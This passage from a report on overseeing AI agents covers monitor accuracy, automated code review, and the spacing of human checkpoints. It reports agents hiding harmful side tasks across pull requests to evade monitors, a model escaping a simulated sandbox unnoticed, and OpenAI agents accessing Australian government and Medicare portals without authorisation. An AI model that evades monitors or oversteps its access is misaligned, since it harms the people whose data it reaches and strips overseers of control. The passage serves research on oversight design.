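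The long and short runs also came from different kinds of task. Software repair runs averaged 287 steps, while customer service runs averaged 55. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against reading the table as showing the effect of length. In two of the five sources, all the methods did worse on the runs with the most text than on those with the least. In the other three, the pattern varied, and accuracy did not consistently fall as more steps followed the error.

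RCTA's results suggest that how a model receives the record matters at least as much as the record's length. RCTA's accuracy does not decline further beyond 63 steps. On the software repairs, the longest runs on average, it found the right step 38% of the time, compared with 1.6% when a model received the whole record at once.

In both benchmarks, the model gets only failed runs and has to locate the error, so neither tests premise 1 directly. A reviewer who flags the database move but blames the wrong step has still stopped the move from going live. An inexact diagnosis can also be useful. When Qi and colleagues gave an agent feedback on its failures and let it try again, its success rate rose from 78% to 87% with feedback from a simple prompt and to 89% with feedback from TrajDebug. Some of the gain may come from the second try itself.

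### Changing only the length

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, varied session length from 2 to 64 turns but kept the task the same. The monitors had to decide whether an assistant serving many customers had given one customer another's data. The assistant stated the relevant value halfway through the session, and the other turns were unrelated tool calls and results.

A monitor given only one session scored about 50%, which is chance, at every length. It could not have done better, because the leaked value looked exactly like a correct one. This is another violation that reviewers can detect only by comparing two runs.

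Xu then gave the monitors two runs of the same request, with only the other customer's data changed between them, and told them to block the answer if the stated value differed. In this test, longer sessions hurt only two of the seven models, from Mistral and Qwen. These were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, losing up to 39 percentage points. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average across all seven declines smoothly with length, but no single model followed that pattern.

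The sessions were synthetic, the models are now old, and comparing one value between two runs is much simpler than reviewing a database move. But this is better evidence about the effect of length than the benchmarks of failed runs, because the extra turns did not change the task. A company also can't rely on tests with short sessions, because the short-session scores of the two models that failed did not predict the failure.

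Models can also miss obvious problems in very short sessions. In some of Xu's two-line examples, the leaked value was the wrong kind of thing for the field, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. Seven models averaged 59% on these, while a 20-line program scored 100%. Splitting such short sessions into smaller units could not have helped, but adding an instruction to check whether the value suited the field raised the average to 84%.

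A monitor may also lack the agent's written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute tested monitors that saw only actions. In those tests, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to escape the weakest simulated sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

### Automated code review by size of change

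*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports the most dramatic figures for code, from a test of five models on 150 changes. It breaks down the results by the size of the change for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did best overall.

| Lines in the change | Changes | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 |
| 10–50 | 10 | 0.800 |
| 50–150 | 34 | 0.070 |
| Over 150 | 14 | 0.043 |

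Almost all of the drop in these figures is between two different kinds of change, so they support premise 1 less strongly than they seem to. The researchers created 100 of the changes by planting a familiar bug in a short piece of code, and none of these changes exceeded 40 lines. The other 50 were real pull requests that fixed bugs. So only about two of the 102 changes in the first two rows were real, and all 48 in the last two rows were. Among the real changes, the score hardly depended on size.

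The answer key for the real pull requests is also doubtful. The researchers generated it automatically by marking the code that each fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, so it may include formatting and other unrelated edits. On another set of 50 real pull requests with a human-curated answer key, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.364 instead of 0.066. Kumar and colleagues recommend splitting large changes by function before a model reviews them, but they didn't test this. One of the three researchers works for a company that sells a code-review tool.

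Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports results from the company's use of its own review tool. The tool found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues each, and in 31% of those under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though they may not mark every finding they disagree with.

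The large changes had fewer than 7.5 findings per 1,000 lines, while the small ones had more than 10, the same pattern as in the Cisco figures. Neither set of figures measures catch rates. A fixed time limit is a less likely explanation here than at Cisco, because the tool assigns more agents to larger changes.

Small changes can be dangerous too. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped people from logging in to a service. The engineer said they would not have caught it.

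### What a code reviewer can look up

A model's access to the rest of the project also affects how well it reviews a change of any size. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built its automated code reviewer. Most earlier systems gave the model only the change, sometimes with a little surrounding code. GPT-5 found many serious problems this way but also raised many false alarms. When OpenAI let it read the whole repository (all the project's files) and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved the results again.

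This is more evidence that a small unit often lacks what a reviewer needs (premise 3). When a model with access to the repository reviews the deleted permission check, it can look for other code that checks permissions.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that extra context can also hurt. Eight models reviewed real pull requests, and all did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the change and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added details such as how the code runs and what the tests cover. Length alone is not a convincing explanation, because the prompts differed by only 500 tokens. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI's reviewer chose what to look up, whereas these models received the same kinds of extra material whether or not it was relevant.

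Even so, when the eight models saw only the change, they found just 15 to 31% of the issues that people had raised. This range only approximates the share of faults the models caught, because the people may have missed some faults and raised points that weren't faults.

OpenAI also measured how the reviewer performed with different amounts of computation, the nearest equivalent to a person's reading time. With a small fraction of the computation the agent had used to write the code, the reviewer still caught a large share of known serious problems. With less computation, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. The test included only problems that people had already confirmed, so it can't show how many others the reviewer missed. OpenAI gives no results by size of change.

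### Why a clean review proves little

OpenAI chose to make its reviewer miss more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore or switch off a tool that wastes their time. It tries to report only those problems for which this value is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that fixing a bug now saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm loses the equivalent of another 30 in time and trust. A comment with a 40% chance of being correct is worth 24 − 10 − 18 = −4 minutes, so the reviewer should not post it. At 60%, the comment is worth 14 minutes. If a fault would take 100 hours to fix later, even a 5% suspicion is worth reporting. The deleted permission check should easily be worth reporting, but only if the reviewer correctly estimates how much harm it could do.

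By late 2025, the tool was reviewing every pull request inside OpenAI, and authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues say it prevented launch-blocking problems and that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes later. They also call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee. Even a very capable reviewer could not offer that guarantee, because the tool is designed to leave out possible problems that are too uncertain to report.

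The reviewer and the agent that writes the code also use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. OpenAI found that the reviewer's comments led to a change 46% of the time on pull requests written entirely by its agent and 53% of the time on those written by people, which it regards as similar effectiveness. But these figures don't account for faults that both the agent and the reviewer miss, because those faults produce no comments.

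### Fresh attention and missing memory

In Anthropic's permission experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed steady throughout a session. If a model starts each review with a new prompt, earlier approvals can't make its later reviews less careful, but it also has no information about earlier units. A person who has approved 50 commands may be inattentive, but may still recall that one of them copied customer records.

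Automated monitors can miss harmful work that is spread over several pull requests. Xu cites experiments by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent hid a harmful side task in a series of pull requests. Monitors remained easy to evade even when they received more of the accumulated history. A group of monitors missed 93% of gradual attacks, but adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the pull requests reduced this to 47%.

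If the company splits the database move into twelve pull requests, a model can review all twelve with the same attention. But if it starts each review afresh and sees only that pull request's 100 lines, it won't connect the deleted permission check to code in another pull request that relied on it. The model needs a way to look up that code, or a record of what the other pull requests changed.

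## Where to place checkpoints in a long task

A company that can't review every step of a long run has to decide where the agent should stop for a check. Frequent stops take up the reviewer's time, but if stops are rare, the agent can build hours of work on a mistake. Engineers solved a similar spacing problem in the 1970s, when long computing jobs often crashed, and researchers have since adapted the idea to AI agents. Their models place checks to minimise lost time. Premise 5, that the check comes before the harm, may require checks in different places because it concerns damage that extra time can't undo.

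### Even spacing

When a long computing job crashed in the 1970s, it had to start again from the beginning unless the program had saved its progress. Saving also took time. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives a rule for how far apart the saves should be. Engineers have used the rule for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

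Young's checkpoints were saves, not reviews. With an agent, saving is usually quick and the review takes the time, so C here stands for the minutes one check takes. Suppose the agent makes λ errors per minute and stops for a check after every T minutes of work. Checking then costs C/T minutes for each minute of work. An error can fall anywhere between two checks, so on average it spoils half an interval, and errors waste λT/2 minutes for each minute of work. The total to minimise is

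C/T + λT/2

A longer interval lowers the cost of checking and raises the cost of errors. The total is lowest where its slope, −C/T² + λ/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2C/λ)

With a five-minute check and one error per 600 minutes, T is √(2 × 5 × 600), or about 77 minutes. The table shows the time lost with other intervals over 600 minutes of work.

| Minutes between checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes of work lost to errors | Total |
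| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| 40 | 75 | 20 | 95 |
| 77 | 39 | 39 | 77 |
| 150 | 20 | 75 | 95 |
| 300 | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| 600 | 5 | 300 | 305 |

The interval doesn't need to be exact. Halving or doubling the best interval adds only 25% to the total, so a company could move a check by half an hour to reach a natural stopping point and lose almost nothing. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so an agent that makes a quarter as many errors can work twice as long between checks.

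In Young's example, an IBM computer lost a job about every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save its progress, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes.

The rule treats C, the time a check takes, as the same for every check, but a reviewer needs longer to read three hours of work than 20 minutes of it. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to get oriented at each check, plus one minute to read every ten minutes of agent work. The reading adds 60 minutes over a 600-minute run however the company spaces the checks, so only the fixed five minutes affect the best interval. A tool that gets reviewers oriented faster is therefore a reason to check more often.

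### Errors that stay hidden until the check

Young assumed that people notice a failure as soon as it happens. That is reasonable for a crash, but an agent that has misread its instructions keeps working. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) notes that late detection complicates the problem, even if someone can identify the last valid save by tracing the error.

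If the reviewer can find the step that went wrong and the agent redoes the work from there, an error spoils half an interval on average, so Young's rule still holds. If the agent has to redo everything since the last check, each error wastes a whole interval, and the best spacing is about √(C/λ), which is 55 minutes in the same example.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact version for language-model agents. Suppose a run has n steps, each wrong with probability ε, and a check after every k steps costs as much as c steps. The expected cost is

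(n/k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)^k

The run has n/k stretches, and each attempt at a stretch takes k steps plus the check. A stretch passes only if all k steps are right, so it takes 1/(1 − ε)^k attempts on average. For 16 steps with a 4.9% error rate and a check that takes one step, the expected total is 34 steps with a check after every step, 24 with one every four steps, and 38 with a single check at the end.

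Zhao and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers, where each result fed into the next. Checking every four steps took the equivalent of 24.2 steps of work, with each check counted as one step. When the researchers counted a check as 4 steps, checking every 8 steps took the least work, and when they counted it as 16, a single final check did. They had predicted both results. But a program did the checking and never made a mistake, so the test shows that the predictions hold for an agent's errors, not how well a real reviewer would do.

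The error rate is also probably uneven. Zhao and colleagues found that the model went wrong much more often at some points in a chain than at others. Similarly, Young observed in 1974 that failures tended to cluster because people thought they had fixed the cause and hadn't.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues, who described the two extremes of checking every step and checking only at the end, built a model that allows for uneven error rates. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most of them dealt with errors in the same way:

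1. They *confirmed* whether the result looked right.
2. If it didn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one.
3. They *corrected* the agent by explaining the mistake.
4. They waited while the agent *redid* the work from that step onwards.

The model puts a time on each of these and calculates where checkpoints would make the expected total lowest. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. Let V(x) be the lowest expected time still needed once the user has confirmed everything up to step x. Then the expected time is

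confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m where the first error could be. It includes V(m − 1) because the user will have to check the redone steps, which the agent may get wrong again.

The formula for each step depends on the expected cost of the steps after it, so the method starts at the end. The last step always has a check, so the method can calculate the expected cost of finishing from just before that step. It then moves back one step at a time, compares the possible positions for the next check, and keeps the one with the lowest expected cost. The schedule is complete when the method reaches the beginning.

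Correction time doesn't affect where to place the checkpoints, because the agent has to get each step right eventually and the expected number of corrections is the same wherever the checks fall.

### A task with two steps

Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 90% chance of success. Confirming, diagnosing a step, and redoing a step each take one minute, and correction time is left out.

Confirming the second step alone takes the user one minute. There is a 10% chance that the step is wrong, in which case diagnosing it takes a minute, redoing it takes another, and the new version must be confirmed with the same chance of error. If W is the expected total time in minutes, then W = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + W), so W is about 1.33. Checking after each of the two steps therefore takes about 2.67 minutes on average.

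With only one check at the end, there are three possibilities:

- Both steps are right (81%). The user confirms and has finished.
- The first step is wrong (10%). The user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the task is back where it started.
- Only the second step is wrong (9%). The user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and only that step still needs confirming, at an expected cost of 1.33.

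If V is the total time in minutes, then V = 1 + 0.10 × (3 + V) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33), so V is 1.88. One final check takes less time here.

| Chance that each step succeeds | One final check | A check after each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 62% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The extra check is worth adding only when the agent gets a step wrong more than about 38% of the time. Longer tasks need intermediate checks at much lower error rates, because more work can depend on one mistake. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only a final check when they succeeded 99% of the time. Even a 99% success rate would not justify skipping intermediate checks in something like the 300-step database move, since only about 5% of such runs would have no errors.

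### Testing the schedule on people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single final check. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person supervised every kind of task both ways, with an error in the same place each time.

Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by 2% when the error was in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the error was near the end. When the only check is at the end, an early error adds the most time because everything after it has to be redone, which is a reason to put more checks near the start.

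The saving would probably be smaller in real use, because the 13.54% comes from pairs of trials that all contained an error. Intermediate checks only add time to a run without errors, and a good agent will have many such runs.

Waiting for the agent also took up 78% of the measured time. With intermediate checks, people spent more time confirming and only about four seconds less diagnosing. Someone who does other work while the agent runs might therefore give it more attention under the new schedule. The experiment also didn't include evenly spaced checks, so it can't show whether people would have done as well with Young's simpler rule.

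### What changes when a check can miss errors

Young's rule, as applied here, and Zhou and colleagues' model both assume that a check finds every error, but people miss some. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In the studies of finished runs described earlier, people missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

If checks catch every error, the final result is correct under any schedule and only the time taken varies, but if checks can miss errors, the schedule also affects how many remain. For example, a 600-minute run might contain one error, equally likely to occur at any point, and be checked either once at the end or eight times, every 75 minutes. The table shows the chance that the error gets past every check.

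| How well the checks work | One check | Eight checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They find every error | 0% | 0% |
| They find 60%, and each covers only new work | 40% | 40% |
| They find 60%, and each covers all the work so far | 40% | 8% |
| They cover only new work, and smaller pieces raise the catch rate to 80% | 40% | 20% |
| They cover only new work, and frequent checks lower the catch rate to 30% | 40% | 70% |

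The second row is closest to Zhou and colleagues' model, in which everything before a passed check counts as correct. Reviewers then get only one chance to find each error, however many checks are added. The 8% in the third row holds only if each check is a fresh chance to find the error. Eight checks of the converted times won't help a reviewer who doesn't know how the old database stored them.

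If fresh looks do help reviewers catch errors they missed earlier, the best interval is shorter. With a 60% catch rate, an error goes uncaught for an average of 0.67 extra checks and spoils 1.17 intervals of work instead of half of one. With that figure, Young's calculation gives a best interval of about 51 minutes instead of 77. This assumes that frequent checks don't make reviewers careless, but evidence from permission prompts suggests they do.

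Independent reviewers may be a better way to get those fresh looks. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for imperfect checks on every step. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting each of 300 steps wrong, a check that catches 60% of errors and never rejects sound work would still leave an error in about 70% of runs. Three independent checks of each step would reduce that to about 18%. Two reviews by the same model are unlikely to be independent, since the model may miss the same error both times.

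Zhou and colleagues' model may also overstate the value of checks, because it assumes that everything after an agent's first error is wrong, but coding agents often notice and repair their own mistakes.

### Time and harm

The more serious problem is that these models count only time. If they allowed for checks that miss errors, they would favour a reviewer who approves everything, because that reviewer never has to diagnose an error or wait for the agent to redo work.

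Zhou and colleagues also treat every error as one the agent can fix by redoing the work. If an agent orders the wrong brand of coffee from an online shop or emails a confidential file to the wrong person, correcting either mistake might take a minute, but the recipient will still have the file. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding money, emotional costs and risk to the model. They also suggest exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

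The value of a check just before an action depends on the chance that the action is harmful, the chance that the reviewer notices, and the size of the harm. Suppose an upload has a 1% chance of exposing customer records, the reviewer catches 60% of such uploads, and the damage equals 500 hours (30,000 minutes) of work. The check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × 30,000 = 180 minutes. If a careless edit is ten times as likely but takes only ten minutes to fix, a check with the same catch rate saves an average of 36 seconds.

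By this calculation, even a poor reviewer can be worth having before a dangerous action. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the check on the upload would still save about 41 minutes on average.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows the uses and limits of a late review. In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). One of the sites was a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

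Australia's prime minister dated the Medicare portal access to 18 June. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breaches in August and told the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the access. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records.

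That review helped establish what the model had reached, and OpenAI apologised and announced stronger safeguards. But it came about two months too late to keep the model out of the portal, and reviewing the run more carefully or in smaller pieces in August could not have changed that.

The incident supports the claim in premise 5 that timing matters. It doesn't show that a person asked in June to approve each action would have stopped the agent. The request might have looked routine, or come after hundreds of harmless ones. A network restriction that blocked unapproved sites would not have depended on anyone's attention.

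Small units do not guarantee an early check, either. A company can review a run one action at a time the next morning, after every action has happened. A reviewer can also read a 1,200-line pull request before any of it reaches customers. Premise 5 holds for small units only if the agent waits for the reviewer's decision.

A company can sometimes delay when harm becomes irreversible. In the database move, it could keep the old database running for a month after the switch. If someone notices in the second week that the agent converted the times wrongly, the old database still has the correct ones. Test environments and saved copies have the same effect. These measures make a later review good enough for many faults, but not for an upload to somebody else's server.

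### Reviewing the plan first

The earliest possible checkpoint is the plan, before the agent has done anything. Mistakes are easy to fix at that point, and early errors waste the most work if they are missed. Zhou and colleagues suggest reviewing plans, partly because early errors often come from a poorly explained goal.

The experiment by He and colleagues with 248 people tested this more directly. Some participants could change the assistant's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while others had to accept it. Separately, some could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan. The four resulting groups were involved in planning, execution, both or neither.

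Being involved helped people fix flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution. In the currency task, for example, splitting the step that combined the two trades would keep the assistant from missing one of them.

But some participants made plans worse by editing them. Being involved also took mental effort, made participants less confident in their decisions, and didn't help them judge when to trust the result. He et al. suspect that plausible plans misled people, and recommend fitting the amount of involvement to the task and the user. The assistant used GPT-3.5, so current agents will write better plans, though their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

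People seem willing to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than single commands. A plan review is also a good time to set limits for the whole run. The plan for the database move may list only "convert the customer file", which doesn't reveal the outside service, but a reviewer can add "customer records must not leave the company" as a rule for later checks.

### Checks that OpenClaw users accepted

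People also have to be willing to keep using a checkpoint. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. A language model labelled what each user cared about and whether they were getting it, and a researcher read a sample of 240 excerpts more closely.

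Users said that setting limits before a run or looking over the results afterward was easy to live with. One user kept a standing rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise left the agent alone.

Requests in the middle of a run caused more trouble, though their frequency was not the main complaint. One user kept getting permission prompts for things they had already requested. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared, and had to keep a browser open to authorise each step by hand. Watching the agent's actions didn't bother people in the same way, and one user called a clear view of those actions "a huge sanity saver".

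Ma and colleagues distinguish between a *gate*, a limit the user sets once; a *record*, which the user can read later; and a *request*, which needs an answer during the run. They recommend that an approval last as long as the agent stays within its scope, and that requests reach users through the chat app they already use.

Lasting approvals carry a risk that these users may not have noticed. In the invoice example, an approval that specified only the recipient would let the agent send the auditor the raw data. A safe approval would also have to specify what the file contains and where the data came from.

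The study can't show which checks work best. People who post about a new agent on Reddit aren't typical users, the same person may have written many of the posts, and the model's labels contain errors. The study also records how much people liked the checks rather than what they caught, and users might be happiest with a check that misses everything. Still, a check that people find unbearable won't protect them for long, because many will switch it off.

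### Comparing the placements

A company can sensibly put checks in at least four places: at fixed intervals, after subtasks, where the agent is likely to be wrong, and just before an irreversible or external action. None of the experiments above compares all four, so the comparison has to rest on what each would show a reviewer.

**Fixed intervals** are the easiest to set up because nobody has to predict where problems will occur. They limit how much work depends on an undiscovered error. But they can interrupt the agent halfway through an edit, when the code doesn't run and a reviewer can't tell an unfinished change from a wrong one. They also prevent sudden harm only by luck. If the agent copies customer records into a temporary file and uploads it ten steps later, a check every 40 steps will fall between the copy and the upload about a quarter of the time, and even then the reviewer would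 see only an ordinary temporary file.

**Finished subtasks** give the reviewer something complete to judge, such as one converted table with its tests. Google similarly advises that a change should be self-contained. Missing the best interval between checkpoints by a moderate amount makes little difference, so waiting for a subtask to finish usually does little harm. In a small example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 linked maths problems. It got the final answer right in 65 of 70 chains when it solved each chain in one go, and in all 70 when it solved the problems one by one and a model checked each answer. It got 67 right when it solved them one by one without the check, but in that version it also reread the full history at every step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

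The agent usually decides when a subtask is finished, which is a weakness. One OpenClaw user complained that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", leaving a placeholder where the real code should be. Ma and colleagues suggest that users write a completion test before the run starts. For a converted table, the test could compare 100 records with the originals, including their times.

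**Checkpoints at points of high uncertainty** focus the reviewer's time where errors are most likely. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a 16-step task had four consecutive steps with a 75% chance of success, while the others had 90% or 95%. The best schedule placed more checks among those four. The estimated success rates can also improve during use. If a kind of step has nine successes and one failure on record, its estimated success rate is 90%. Two more failures lower it to 9 out of 12, or 75%, and the schedule adds checks.

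Placing checkpoints where uncertainty is high works for mistakes that past experience can predict or that the agent itself suspects. An agent that never considered the time zone won't flag it as a doubt. The schedule also needs to account for how much work a mistake would destroy. A deletion that goes wrong once in a thousand times and destroys 10,000 minutes of work has an expected loss of 10 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes for an edit that goes wrong 30% of the time and takes five minutes to fix. A schedule based only on uncertainty would check the edit rather than the deletion, even though the deletion has the larger expected loss.

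**The moment before an irreversible or outside action** is the only one of the four placements chosen to prevent harm. OpenAI's Auto-review takes roughly this approach by reviewing the agent's requests to leave its sandbox. At the rate in OpenAI's illustration, about 22 of the 300 steps in the database move would need a decision. That is few enough for a person to read each one properly, or for an automated reviewer to send only the doubtful ones to a person.

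Placing checkpoints before particular actions requires someone to know which actions need one, which is difficult because a harmless-looking command can delete files. The reviewer also needs the history of the data involved. These checkpoints can come very late, so the agent may have spent hours on work that it has to redo.

The faults in the database move show how much the placements differ.

| Fault | Every 40 steps | After each subtask | Where the agent is unsure | Before irreversible or outside actions |
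| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted permission check | Visible if the reviewer reads that edit | Visible, and a login test could reveal it | Only if the agent doubts the deletion | Visible before the code goes live |
| Upload of customer records | Usually too late | Probably too late | Only if the agent questions the service | In time, if the reviewer knows what the file contains |
| Wrong time zone | Looks normal | Visible if someone compares the times with the originals | Only if the agent noticed the choice | In time, if someone compares the times before the old database goes |
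| Forgotten billing program | Nothing to see | Nothing to see | Nothing to see | In time, if the reviewer has a list of programs that use the database |

The upload needs its own check because it can happen at any point in the run. The other three faults do no lasting damage until the company goes live with the new system or retires the old one, so a careful review before the switch could still catch them all. By then, though, the agent may have converted every table with the time zone mistake. Comparing a few records after the first table would take minutes and avoid having to redo most of that work.
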